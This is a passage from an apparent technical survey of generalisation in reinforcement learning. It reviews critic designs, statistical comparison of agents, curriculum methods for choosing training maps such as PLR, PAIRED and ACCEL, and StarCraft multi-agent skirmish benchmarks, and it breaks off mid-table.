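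A scheduling problem shows how large the effect can be. In *Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments*, Mao, Bojja Venkatakrishnan and colleagues (2018) trained an agent to send incoming jobs to one of two servers. The best rule is to choose the shorter queue, but a standard agent struggled to learn it because a burst of large jobs could make a good choice look bad. When the critic also received the sequence of future jobs, the variance of the policy's updates fell by a factor of 50 and the test reward rose by 33%. Mao and colleagues prove that such a critic does not bias learning as long as the agent's actions cannot influence the extra information. A randomly generated map meets this condition because it is fixed before the first move, but an opponent's future moves do not because they respond to what the agent does.

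*Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) argues that a critic that cannot distinguish between maps causes problems beyond noise. In its example, two maps share a position in which the same action is best. On the easy map, the better action leads to a return of 1 and the worse action to 0.9. On the hard map, the returns are 0.2 and 0. As the policy improves, the critic's estimate for the position approaches 0.6, the average of 1 and 0.2. The worse action on the easy map then has an advantage of +0.3, while the better action on the hard map has an advantage of −0.4.

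For a simplified problem with a single decision and fixed rewards, Liu and colleagues prove that training with either kind of critic eventually leads to the best policy. With a map-specific critic, every update after some point makes the best action more likely, whereas with the other critic some updates continue to make it less likely, however long training lasts. This difference matters in practice because real training ends after a limited number of games, possibly before the agent reaches the best policy.

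### When the policy and critic share a network

A critic's value estimates need to reflect which maps are easy, but the critic usually shares most of its network with the policy. Any features that the shared layers extract to identify a map for the critic are therefore available to the policy too.

Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the problem with two levels of Ninja, a Procgen game in which the player runs and jumps to a goal on the right. Both levels start with the same arrangement of platform and bombs, so the best first action is the same. A PPO agent completed one level in 24 steps and the other in 50. The goal is worth 10 points, so with a discount factor of 0.999 per step, the starting positions are worth about 9.76 and 9.51. The first image does not show how long the level is, but the shorter level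 has a black background and the longer one has a blue background, so the critic can reduce its error by associating black with a higher value. If the policy also comes to depend on the background, it may fail on a new level with a different colour.

To look for this effect, Raileanu and Fergus trained PPO on sets of 200 to 10,000 levels. Agents trained on more levels scored higher on unseen levels, even though their critics had larger errors. This fits the account but is weak evidence for it, because the number of levels could have caused both changes. On a Ninja level, the value estimate rose almost steadily with each step towards the goal for an agent trained on 200 levels, but not for one trained on 10,000. The steady rise looks as if the estimate reflected the number of steps left.

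Some map-specific knowledge is useful, such as the distance between the bases and the number of mines, which help to predict the result on new maps too. The exact pattern of mountains in one corner may predict the result just as well on the training maps, but only because it identifies the map. With four or five training maps, training does little to make the critic rely on the first kind of feature rather than the second.

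### Phasic Policy Gradient

*Phasic Policy Gradient* (Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues, 2020) reports that the obvious solution, giving the policy and critic fully separate networks, made PPO perform much worse on Procgen. The paper attributes this to the policy relying on the critic's training signal to learn useful features from images.

Phasic Policy Gradient (PPG) shares the features without training both tasks at once. It keeps separate policy and critic networks and alternates between two phases. In the first, it trains each network through 32 rounds of PPO updates and stores the data. In the second, the policy network learns to predict values through an extra output, using six passes over all the stored data. A penalty keeps its action probabilities close to what they were before the phase began.

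PPG learned faster than a carefully tuned PPO in nearly every Procgen game. Cobbe and colleagues also varied how many times each network trained on the same data. One pass was almost always enough for the policy, while PPO, which has to train the policy and critic together, did best with three. This suggests that the extra passes in PPO mainly help the critic. A single-network version of PPG that blocked the critic from changing the shared layers during the first phase did almost as well as the two-network version. The advantage therefore came mostly from reducing interference between the two tasks rather than from having more parameters.

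These experiments do not show whether PPG transfers better to new maps. They used at most three training runs per setting, drew levels from the full generator and measured how quickly the agents learned. The evidence on transfer comes from the 2020 Procgen competition. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021) reports that the top two teams in the generalisation category used variants of PPG, though both had also made other changes.

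### IDAAC predicts advantages instead of values

Raileanu and Fergus agreed that the policy network needs an additional learning task, but thought value prediction was the wrong one. Their algorithm, Decoupled Advantage Actor-Critic (DAAC), trains a separate critic and trains the policy network to predict advantages. Moving right can have the same advantage in two levels of different lengths even when their values differ, so predicting advantages should depend less on identifying the level.

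IDAAC (the I stands for "invariant") adds a third network, which receives the policy network's features from two moments in an episode and predicts which came first. The policy network learns to make this prediction as uncertain as possible, which leads it to discard information about how much of the level remains.

Raileanu and Fergus trained each method on 200 easy levels per game for 25 million steps, with ten seeds. On a scale where PPO scores 100, IDAAC averaged 163.7 on unseen levels and PPG 152.2. On the training levels, IDAAC averaged 132.2 and PPG 144.5. One would expect this pattern if IDAAC memorises less. DAAC alone scored 162.3 on unseen levels. IDAAC's 1.4-point lead over DAAC has a standard error of about 2.8, so the average gives no clear evidence that hiding the passage of time helps.

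In a smaller test on four games with five seeds, agents did worse when the policy network predicted values instead of advantages, even though they had a separate critic. This test supports the explanation more directly than the overall scores do, because it changes only the prediction task.

### Delayed critics

In *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Moon, Lee and Song (2022) argue that the critic itself memorises. With a fixed number of training steps, more levels mean less data per level, so the critic may learn the values of individual positions without finding a rule that connects them. To test this, they measured "stiffness", the similarity between the critic's weight updates for two positions. When stiffness is high, correcting the estimate for one position tends to improve the estimate for the other. The stiffness of PPG's critic fell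 as the number of training levels increased.

Discouraging large value estimates improved both training and test scores in the game BigFish, but the estimates stopped rising too early. Delayed-Critic Policy Gradient (DCPG) also lowers value estimates, but this effect fades as training continues. The policy and critic share one network. While the policy trains, a penalty keeps the value estimates from changing much. After several rounds, the critic trains on all the accumulated data while another penalty keeps the policy from changing much. Because the critic lags behind an improving policy, it underestimates returns early in training. It also never trains on only the latest small batch, which would be easier to memorise.

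Moon and colleagues used 200 easy levels, 25 million steps, ten training runs per method and 100 test episodes per run. The table compares their scores with those of Raileanu and Fergus. DDCPG is DCPG with an added task, in which the network learns to distinguish real transitions from false ones.

| Method | Training levels, Raileanu and Fergus | Unseen levels, Raileanu and Fergus | Unseen levels, Moon and colleagues |
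|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| PPG | 144.5 | 152.2 | 160.3 |
| DAAC | 131.0 | 162.3 | 136.7 |
| IDAAC | 132.2 | 163.7 | – |
| DCPG | – | – | 184.5 |
| DDCPG | – | – | 202.2 |

DAAC beats PPG in the original DAAC study but clearly loses to it in the study by Moon and colleagues. Moon and colleagues note that the original DAAC results used different settings for each game, whereas they used one set of settings per method for all games. DAAC's lead in the original study may therefore come more from tuning than from predicting advantages.

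DCPG scored higher than PPG in nine games, lower in six and the same in one. Dividing each score by PPO's gives great weight to games in which PPO did badly. BigFish and Dodgeball, where PPO scored only 3.4 and 1.9, account for about 93% of DCPG's average lead over PPG. Moon and colleagues also found significant improvements with other ways of combining the scores, including one that ignores the extremes, but delaying the critic clearly helps much more in some games than in others.

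They also tried to separate the two possible benefits of delaying the critic, better advantages and better features. In one variant, a separate critic trained as intensively as PPG's supplied the advantages, and the delayed critic only trained the policy's features. This variant still beat PPG on unseen levels, so delay seems to help at least partly by improving the policy network's features.

### Later tests of the explanation

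In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) measured how much information the networks' features contain about which training level the agent is in. When they gave PPO's policy and critic separate networks, the policy's features contained 20% less of this information than the shared features had, and the critic's contained 35% more, as Raileanu and Fergus had predicted.

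Garcin and colleagues also prove a limit on the generalisation gap:

gap ≤ √( 2D² · I / L ).

Here L is the number of training levels, D is the width of the range of possible returns, and I is the information that the policy's features contain about the level. If returns run from −1 to 1, D is 2, and if the features identify the level perfectly, I is ln L. With 200 levels, the gap can then be at most 0.46. With four, the limit rises to 1.67, close to the largest possible gap of 2. The limit therefore guarantees almost nothing for an agent trained on four maps if its policy can tell them apart, though the agent may still generalise well.

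Other results complicate the original account. Garcin and colleagues added advantage prediction to PPO, PPG and DCPG, and it made no noticeable difference to performance. They also found that fully separate policy and value networks improved PPO on both training and test levels, and beat a shared network with four times as many parameters. This second result contradicts the finding that led Cobbe and colleagues to develop PPG. One difference is that Garcin and colleagues trained on a limited set of levels, while the PPG experiments used the full generator, but neither study tested whether this explains the disagreement.

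They also examined why PPG benefits from training the policy network to predict values if value prediction encourages memorisation. Performance improved only when this training used large and varied batches. Training on many levels together may push the network towards value-related features that apply across levels, while a small batch lets it learn features specific to a few. On this view, the variety of the data matters more than whether the network predicts values or advantages.

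The critic still influences the policy when the two use separate networks, because its estimates determine the advantages. Garcin and colleagues found that the policy's features contained 37% more information about values after separation, even though the policy network no longer learned to predict values. They attribute the increase to the critic steering the agent towards situations that contain more information about values.

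Liu and colleagues gave the level number to the critic but not to the policy. In their Procgen agents, the policy and critic shared a network up to the last layer, where the critic had a separate output for each of 200 training levels. Over ten seeds, this raised the average score by 40.8% on 600 unseen levels and by 24.2% on the training levels, compared with an ordinary critic. The gain may be larger on unseen levels because the separate outputs store the differences between levels, leaving less for the shared layers to store, but Liu and colleagues did not measure this.

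A test with CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a cart, supports this explanation more directly. Separate critic outputs improved learning when two levels had different gravity. They made no difference when gravity was the same, or when all data went through one of the two outputs, so extra parameters cannot explain the benefit. In BipedalWalker, where a simulated robot walks over generated terrain, the average return on unseen terrain rose from 90.7 to 190.4. Giving the terrain number to the policy as well made performance collapse on both training and test terrains.

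The Procgen percentages are less impressive given the actual scores, because part of the average gain comes from games that the agents played very badly. In Miner, the separate outputs raised the score from 0.53 to 0.80, a gain of 51%, but Keshari measured 1.17 for random play on easy levels. The comparison is rough because half of the training levels used by Liu and colleagues were hard, and because they evaluated agents by always taking the most probable action, which Keshari found to be disastrous in Miner.

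The method also needs maps to recur during training. It could work for a handful of fixed strategy-game maps, but if a generator almost never repeats a map, each critic output has only one game to learn from. The critic would then need a description of the map, such as its size or the distance between bases, instead of a map number.

### Rainbow's unstable training

With its default settings, the Rainbow algorithm hardly learned anything on Procgen. Unlike PPO, Rainbow estimates the return of every possible action, normally takes the action with the highest estimate, and learns from a large store of past experience. In the Procgen benchmark paper, Cobbe and colleagues also conjectured that the diversity of the levels destabilised Rainbow by producing high-variance gradients. A gradient is the direction in which each update changes the network's weights.

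Cobbe and colleagues therefore ran eight copies of the algorithm with the same weights and averaged their gradients, which divides the variance by eight if the gradients are independent. This differs from parameter averaging, which matters for Generals.io and combines the weights of networks. Performance improved greatly, but Rainbow still beat PPO in only some games and did badly in others, and they could not diagnose the remaining instability.

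The improvement shows that noisy gradients were part of the problem, but not that the noise came from differences between levels. Averaging also reduces noise from the agent's random actions and from sampling the stored experience. A direct test would compare the noise in Rainbow's gradients on one level and on many.

*Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers explanations that do not require varied levels. Algorithms in the Rainbow family update an action's estimate using the highest estimate in the next position. Suppose an action earns a reward r. Its estimate rises, and because the next position looks similar, the network also raises the estimate for the same action there. That higher estimate then raises the first one further. In the extreme case, the estimate climbs to r/(1 − γ),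 where γ is the discount factor, or 100 times the reward if γ is 0.99. Chen and colleagues found signs of this loop in Alien, an Atari game without generated levels. Averaging gradients would not remove the error, because it is systematic.

They identify two more problems. Noise matters because a small error can change which of two similar actions has the higher estimate, and a few weights can grow too large. Their improved algorithm performed competitively on Procgen, but they did not repeat the original Rainbow experiment. Any of these problems, as well as differences between levels, may therefore have contributed to Rainbow's failure.

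### How many games and training runs a comparison needs

Variance also affects comparisons between agents. If an agent wins about half of n independent games, the standard error of its win rate is √(0.25/n). For 100 games this is 5 percentage points, and the 95% interval is about ±10 points. The 95% interval for the difference between two such agents' win rates is about ±14 points. Narrowing it to ±5 points takes almost 770 games per agent.

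These figures assume a new random map for every game. Suppose instead that a researcher plays ten games on each of ten maps, again with win rates of 90% on half of all maps and 10% on the rest. The variance is 0.16 between maps and 0.09 within them. The standard error is √(0.16/10 + 0.09/100) = 0.13, which gives an interval of roughly ±25 points for the same total of 100 games. More games on the same ten maps would hardly narrow the interval.

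Testing two agents on the same maps makes the comparison more precise when the same maps are hard for both. If their win rates on each map are equal, the differences between maps cancel, and the uncertainty of a 100-game comparison falls from ±14 to about ±8 percentage points. Keshari did this, testing trained agents and random play on identical sets of levels, with 384 episodes per training run.

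More test games cannot compensate for too few training runs, because they measure each trained network more precisely, while a claim about a method concerns all the networks it might produce. If win rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points, three runs tested in 1,000 games each give a 95% confidence interval of about ±25 points for the method's average win rate. The interval is this wide partly because three runs give a poor estimate of how much runs vary. With ten runs, it narrows to about ±7 points.

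In BigFish, Keshari's trained agents averaged 2.82 on unseen levels against 0.84 for random play, and all six runs beat the random score. But the runs varied so much that the difference was not statistically significant after he corrected for testing eight games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) found substantial uncertainty in median benchmark scores even with 50 runs. It recommends reporting confidence intervals, and it found that the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the scores, is much more stable than the median.

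Researchers also need to state which version of the policy they tested. Keshari examined the code of eleven Procgen projects that test on unseen levels and found that six report a running average collected during training. That average mixes results from several versions of the policy, so it does not measure how well the final one performs.

To show that one method generalises better than another, a study therefore needs several training runs of each, comparable tuning, the same opponents and many shared unseen maps. It also needs scores on the training maps, since a method that improves equally on training and unseen maps may be better at learning overall rather than at generalising. Comparing two generalisation gaps requires four win rates. With 100 independent games for each, the difference between the gaps is uncertain by about ±20 points, before accounting for variation between training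 runs.

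## Choosing which maps to train on

Most of the agents described so far were trained on maps drawn uniformly at random. Many of their games were therefore on maps that the agent always won or always lost, which taught it little. Justesen and colleagues made the maps harder when the agent won and easier when it lost, but that requires a generator with a difficulty setting. Since 2020, researchers have developed methods, known as "unsupervised environment design", that choose maps based on how the agent performs on them. Almost all the evidence for these methods comes from mazes, Procgen and simulated robots.

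### Replaying the levels the critic misjudges

Prioritized Level Replay (PLR), which Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020) introduced in *Prioritized Level Replay*, gives every level a score each time the agent plays it. The score is the average size of the advantages over the T steps of the episode:

score = (1/T) · ( |A₁| + |A₂| + … + |A_T| ).

Taking absolute values stops positive and negative errors from cancelling. If the agent always fails or always completes a level, the critic soon learns to predict the return and the score is low. On a level the agent has just begun to complete, the returns keep changing and the critic's predictions lag behind them, so the score is high. PLR therefore favours levels at the edge of the agent's ability without any outside measure of difficulty.

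PLR turns scores into probabilities by ranking the levels and giving the level at rank k a weight of (1/k)^(1/β). Jiang and colleagues used β = 0.1 on Procgen, which makes the first three weights 1, 1/1,024 and 1/59,049, so the top level gets almost all the probability. PLR then mixes these probabilities with a second set, proportional to the number of episodes since each level was last played, giving 90% of the weight to the first set and 10% to the second.

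Suppose there are only three levels, and the agent last played the first-, second- and third-ranked ones 10, 30 and 60 episodes ago. Their probabilities of being replayed are then about 91%, 3% and 6%. The third level is more likely than the second because it has waited longer. The top level rarely stays on top, because every replay updates its score and the critic's errors shrink as it learns the level.

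Old levels need revisiting because each score reflects the agent's policy when it last played that level. A level that was too hard a thousand episodes ago may now be manageable, but its stored score would still be low. Jiang and colleagues found that PLR improved on uniform sampling only when it used both the scores and the time since each level was last played.

PLR averaged 128% of uniform sampling's score on unseen levels when agents trained on 200 easy Procgen levels for 25 million steps, with ten runs per game. The gain was statistically significant in 10 of the 16 games. BigFish, Plunder and Leaper accounted for nearly three-quarters of the average gain, while scores in Maze and Heist hardly changed. Combining PLR with an image-augmentation method raised the average to 176%, compared with 130% for the augmentation alone, so the two seem to address different weaknesses.

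PLR can also compensate for a smaller set of training maps. In grid mazes of graded difficulty, agents trained with PLR on 6,000 levels scored higher on new levels than agents trained on levels sampled uniformly from all 4 billion or so. Each method had only three runs, but the result suggests that the number of training maps is a poor guide to generalisation when most of them are too easy or too hard.

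*DRED* (Garcin, Doran and colleagues, 2024) offers another explanation for PLR's success, based on the limit on the generalisation gap from the previous section. A critic can reach zero error on its training levels only if the network can tell them apart. When PLR drops levels with small errors, it stops collecting data from the levels the network has begun to memorise. In Procgen, a simple classifier using the network's features could identify which of 200 levels the agent was playing 49% of the time under uniform sampling and 35% under PLR. A rule that directly avoided recognisable levels reduced this to 19% but gave the worst test scores of all the rules because the agent learned less overall.

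### Regret as the gap between two players

PLR can only choose among maps that a generator happens to produce. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) trained a network to build the maps. They rewarded it for regret, which is the best return possible on a map minus the return the agent actually gets. Rewarding the network whenever the agent does badly would not work, because the easiest way to make an agent fail is to wall off the goal. Regret removes that incentive because it is zero on an impossible map.

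Nobody knows the best possible return on a new map, so their method, PAIRED, estimates it with a second agent. The map builder places the starting point, the goal and then the obstacles, one at a time. Both agents play the map several times, and

regret ≈ best return of the second agent − average return of the main agent.

The main agent learns to reduce this difference, while the second agent and the map builder learn to increase it. If the second agent's best return is 0.8 and the main agent averages 0.3, the map builder receives 0.5. Since faster solutions earn higher returns, the builder's reward is highest for the easiest map that the second agent solves and the main agent fails. Once the main agent learns to solve that map, the builder has to find a harder one. The estimate gives zero to a solvable map that neither agent can solve yet, which is a weakness.

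Dennis and colleagues tested the agents on mazes designed by people. PAIRED agents solved one called Labyrinth in 40% of trials and another called Maze in 18%. Agents trained on uniformly random obstacles solved neither. These percentages are imprecise because they come from five runs of ten trials each. Random obstacles almost never form long corridors, which the builder learned to make.

Dennis and colleagues also prove that if training reaches an equilibrium, the main agent's policy has the smallest possible worst-case regret. But training three networks against each other often fails to reach one. A later form of PLR did better in practice. It scores random maps by estimated regret, keeps the highest-scoring ones in a buffer and trains the agent only on those.

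*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) added map editing to this scheme with a method called ACCEL. ACCEL starts with empty rooms. It repeatedly trains the agent on a map from the buffer, adds or removes a few walls, and keeps the edited map if its estimated regret is high. This assumes that similar maps have similar regret. If they do, one useful map leads to many others, and the maps become more complex in small steps.

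ACCEL agents solved 53% of 51 × 51-cell mazes, far larger than any in training, compared with 25% for PLR. This transfer is less surprising given that the agent sees only its immediate surroundings, so its input stays the same size in a larger maze. Successful agents also roughly kept to the left-hand wall, which works in a connected maze of any size. Strategy games have no equally simple rule that works regardless of map size.

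In a walking task, ACCEL's score was almost three times PLR's. When Parker-Holder and colleagues removed parts of ACCEL, they found that starting with simple maps mattered more for walking than for mazes. They compared methods after equal numbers of network updates, a measure that does not count the games a method plays only to score maps.

### Choosing the map and the opponent together

In a game with an opponent, regret depends on the opponent as well as the map. An open map may be hard against a player who attacks at once and easy against one who hides. *MAESTRO* (Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the following regrets for four maps and three opponents.

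| Opponent | Map 1 | Map 2 | Map 3 | Map 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.325 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.325 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.3 | |

Choosing the map and the opponent separately, each by highest average regret, gives map 3 and opponent C, which together have a regret of 0.4. The best pair to train on is map 1 with opponent A, which has a regret of 0.6, although neither has the highest average.

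MAESTRO stores frozen copies of the agent from earlier in training to use as opponents, and gives each one its own buffer of high-regret maps. It usually selects the opponent whose buffer holds the map with the highest regret, but every other opponent has a small chance of being selected. It then draws a map from the chosen opponent's buffer. The copies have to be frozen because a stored regret becomes wrong if the opponent keeps learning, as it does in ordinary self-play.

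Samvelyan and colleagues tested MAESTRO on a two-player car race and on LaserTag, in which two players hunt each other through a small maze. They compared it with six combinations that each paired a method for choosing maps with a separate method for choosing opponents. Over ten runs in LaserTag and five in the race, MAESTRO's agents won more of their matches against the other methods' agents on human-designed maps. On average over a few of these maps, they even beat agents trained for the same number of updates on only the map being played.

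In LaserTag, MAESTRO chose increasingly large mazes and then smaller ones. Large mazes were useful while the agent was learning to find its way. Once the opponents had become competent, smaller mazes had higher regret because the players met sooner and more often. The best map size for training therefore depended on the opponent's skill, and a fixed schedule from small to large would not have returned to smaller mazes.

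For cooperative games, *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) also selects maps and partners jointly. It reports better results from favouring pairs with low returns than from selecting them by estimated regret, although some of the selected pairs were too hard for the agent to learn from.

### Do regret estimates measure regret?

PLR and ACCEL have no second agent, so they estimate regret from the critic. One common estimate averages the positive advantages in an episode. Another takes the highest return the agent has earned on the map and subtracts the critic's current estimate. Suppose the agent always earns the maximum return of 1 on a map, but the critic keeps estimating 0.6. The true regret is zero, but the second formula gives 0.4, so the method keeps choosing a map the agent has mastered.

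Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested whether this happens. They took the best PLR agent in a robot navigation task, where the robot senses only the distance to nearby obstacles, and collected 2,500 maps spread evenly over success rates from 0 to 1. The first estimate correlated weakly with whether the agent solved a map only some of the time, but it was so noisy that it ranked already solved maps among the useful ones. The second estimate showed no such correlation and was slightly correlated with the success rate. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the critic is the cause, because it has to judge positions from very limited observations.

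They proposed a score that does not use the critic. If the agent solves a map with probability p, its learnability is

p(1 − p).

The first factor, p, is the chance of a success to learn from, and the second, 1 − p, is the room for improvement. A map the agent solves half the time scores 0.25, the maximum. At p = 0.05 or p = 0.95 the score is 0.0475, about a fifth as much, and at 0 or 1 it is zero. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, p(1 − p) is also the variance of the result on that map. The method therefore favours maps where results vary most between attempts, while the critic described in the previous section is meant to remove variation between maps.

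After every 50 updates, the Sampling for Learnability algorithm plays 5,000 random maps with the current policy. It keeps the 1,000 with the highest p(1 − p), where p is the policy's success rate on a map. Until the next selection, it fills half of each training batch with these maps and half with random ones.

In single-robot navigation, all methods had similar average success over random maps. The new method did better on the maps where each agent was weakest, even though Rutherford and colleagues gave it fewer updates so that its total computing time matched ACCEL's. It clearly outperformed the others with four robots, where PLR and ACCEL had failed to beat uniform sampling. The hand-designed test maps for that task had one to ten robots, but the reported averages combine all the robot counts, so they are weak evidence about transfer to larger teams.

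The criticism applies more to estimates of regret than to regret itself. When Rutherford and colleagues used 1 − p as the score and allowed only solvable maps, the agent did as well as with learnability. When they also allowed impossible maps, the score selected those and the agent did poorly. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) has since adopted the learnability score, p(1 − p), while *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) looks for better estimates of regret.

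### Drift away from the target maps

Choosing maps changes the distribution the agent learns from, and the chosen maps may differ from those it will face in the test. Garcin and colleagues, in *DRED*, measure the cost as

shift gap = average return on maps as the method samples them − average return on all training maps, equally weighted.

As the number of training levels grew in the Procgen game Miner, the generalisation gap under PLR shrank because scores on the full training set fell, while scores on unseen levels stopped improving. The agent still did well on the levels PLR chose for it.

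Methods that generate new maps can drift further from the original maps. Garcin and colleagues built a grid world in which moss tends to lie near the goal and lava far from it, so an agent with a narrow view should follow the moss. They supplied 512 such maps. Uniformly random maps and ACCEL's edits do not preserve this pattern. Agents trained on them did badly on both the 512 maps and new ones, so their generalisation gaps were small.

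*DRED* addresses this by training a generative model on the 512 maps and using it to produce similar ones. The agent trains mostly on the originals at first, and the share of generated maps rises gradually. The agent's return on new maps was 1.2 times that of the next best method, and on mazes with nine times the area, it solved three times as many. A version that used ACCEL's random edits but kept the gradual schedule came second, ahead of every method without such a schedule, so a good part of the benefit came from continuing to train on the original maps.

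SAMPLR also addresses this objection, using a second simulator to correct the training data for the changed distribution, but it needs direct access to the true distribution of maps. Sampling for Learnability draws half its maps at random, which should limit the drift. Dennis and colleagues conceded at the outset that map design may be unnecessary in games where the designer has an accurate model of the test. A strategy game with a published map generator is such a case, and the generator can supply both the maps to choose from and a steady share of unselected ones. The objection is stronger when the test maps are few and made by hand.

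### Comparisons at equal cost

Many of the early results gave some methods more simulated games than others. Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026), in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, removed most of this difference. They trained five types of simulated four-legged robot to walk over generated terrain with 14 ways of choosing it, using the same PPO agent, the same number of simulation steps and five runs each. Steps spent on scoring terrain counted towards the total. (PAIRED's second agent did not, so PAIRED used twice as many.)

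The table shows the percentage of successful episodes for two of the robots. The random terrain has a quarter of the full difficulty, and the held-out terrain consists of structured types, such as stairs and trenches, that no method trained on.

| Training terrain | Go1, random | Go1, held-out | Barkour, random | Barkour, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 34.9 | 30.2 | 20.9 | 22.3 |
| Uniform, but always easy | 61.6 | 38.6 | 59.5 | 28.3 |
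| Difficulty follows success | 62.3 | 45.8 | 60.1 | 42.8 |
| PLR | 45.9 | 38.3 | 33.5 | 37.0 |
| PLR scored by p(1 − p) | 45.1 | 40.5 | 31.1 | 45.2 |
| ACCEL | 53.7 | 45.1 | 54.7 | 38.3 |
| PAIRED | 28.9 | 37.3 | 23.0 | 27.1 |

PLR beat uniform sampling on these two robots, but on the other three it made no significant difference on random terrain. Training only on easy terrain, which needs no scores or buffer, did better than PLR on random terrain. This suggests that part of ACCEL's advantage in earlier studies came from starting with easy terrain. On held-out terrain, however, robots trained only on easy terrain did worse than those trained with methods that moved on to harder terrain.

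Across all five robots and four test sets, the method that adjusts difficulty to the agent's success was the best or statistically tied with the best in 13 of 20 cases, compared with 11 for ACCEL and none for uniform sampling. Uniform sampling fell short even on the full-difficulty tests, which use exactly the distribution it trains on. Training on the test distribution therefore does not guarantee the best result when most of the maps are too hard for an agent starting training.

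PAIRED did poorly except on one robot, for which all methods had low scores. In *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023) had reported changes that made PAIRED comparable to PLR and ACCEL in mazes, car racing and two-dimensional walking. Gilewicz and colleagues found that one of these changes made almost no difference on random terrain, and another left one type of robot unable to walk. The rankings may also change with longer training, since the Go1 and Barkour robots were still improving when training ended.

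Results from 2025 are mixed too. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) compares PLR with uniform sampling on hand-designed grid problems. On one maze, PLR raised the success rate from 6% to 62%. When the training tasks were matched to the maps, however, PLR reached 20% and uniform sampling 28%, and on many other problems both stayed near zero. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that provably converges in a zero-sum setting, whereas earlier guarantees assumed convergence. The method outperformed previous ones in two of three environments.

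### What is missing for strategy games

No published study appears to have tested any of these methods on a full strategy game, with an economy, unit production and an opponent on generated maps. The closest is *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (2026), which includes two variants of PLR in a comparison on StarCraft skirmishes and reports no known earlier test of this kind in that setting. It measures win rates after another ten million steps of training on each test task, on the grounds that zero-shot transfer between the skirmishes is unlikely to succeed. Another StarCraft study, *Overcoming Environmental Meta-Stationarity in MARL via Adaptive Curriculum and Counterfactual Group Advantage* (2025), adapts the strength of the built-in opponent but not the choice of map.

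Learnability can't distinguish between symmetric maps in self-play if draws are impossible. An agent playing its own copy wins half the time on every such map, so they all score 0.25. Using frozen opponents, as in MAESTRO, avoids this. But a 50% win rate may also reflect luck, for instance when the opponent picks at random between two openings and the agent can't see which. For this sort of reason, Rutherford and colleagues limit their score to tasks that have deterministic dynamics and end in either success or failure.

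The computation needed to score maps is another obstacle. At the default settings, each round of scoring plays 5,000 maps for 2,000 steps each, or 10 million steps. A simulator that runs thousands of games at once on a graphics card can do this quickly, but one that runs a few dozen takes much longer. Playing fewer games per map makes the estimates unreliable. If an agent's true win rate on a map is 5%, it has about a 60% chance of winning none of ten games, in which case the map scores zero even though the agent has begun to learn it. A hand-set curriculum, such as the one over the distance between the generals in Generals.io, needs no scoring games.

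## StarCraft skirmishes with random teams and starting positions

Small battles in StarCraft II are a standard test for teams of learning agents. In the best-known set, the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), policies that observe almost nothing of the battlefield can win some battles. Its successor, SMACv2, randomises the armies and their starting positions, and the same algorithms win far less often there than in SMAC.

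### Fourteen fixed battles

A full game of StarCraft II involves an economy, construction and combat. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (SMAC; Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) keeps only the combat. In each of its 14 battles, two ready-made armies meet, and the learning side wins if it destroys the enemy before time runs out. In some battles the armies are equal, such as 3 Stalkers (which shoot) and 5 Zealots (which fight at close range) on each side. In others the enemy has more units, such as when 27 Marines face 30, or 6 Zealots have to block a narrow corridor against 24 Zerglings. StarCraft's built-in scripted AI commands the enemy and orders an attack at the start of every game.

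SMAC treats each unit as a separate agent. A unit observes the position, health and type of other units within a radius of 9, and it can attack enemies within a radius of 6. It cannot tell a distant teammate from a dead one. It can move in one of four directions, stop, or attack a particular enemy, which gives it between 7 and 70 actions depending on the battle. The team shares a reward for damage, kills and victory. The training algorithm may use the full state of the battlefield, but the trained policies must act only on what each unit observes.

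Two algorithms appear in most comparisons. MAPPO is PPO with a critic that receives the full state. QMIX, like Rainbow, estimates the value of actions. Each unit i has an estimate Qᵢ for its own action, and a mixing network combines these into a value for the team:

Q_team = f(Q₁, …, Qₙ; s), with ∂Q_team/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every unit i,

where s is the full state. Because of the condition on the right, a higher estimate for one unit never lowers the team's value. If every unit picks the action it rates highest, the team therefore also gets the joint action with the highest estimated value, and the units don't need the mixing network during play.

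By 2022, the best algorithms won nearly all their games in most of the battles.

### Policies without observations

Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, suspected that SMAC had become easy because agents could win its battles without reacting to what they observed. To test this, they trained "open-loop" policies, which received only the current timestep and the unit's identity. Such a policy can learn that unit 3 should attack enemy 2 at step 12, but it can't check where enemy 2 is. They trained these policies with MAPPO, and then with QMIX on the battles that MAPPO had not fully solved, using three seeds each.

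| Learning side | Enemy | Result of the open-loop policies |
|---|---|---|
| 2 Stalkers, 3 Zealots | The same | Equal to the full policy |
| 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | The same | Equal to the full policy |
| 1 Colossus, 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | The same | Equal to the full policy |
| 20 Zerglings, 4 Banelings | The same | Equal to the full policy |
| 27 Marines | 30 Marines | High win rate, but well below the full policy |
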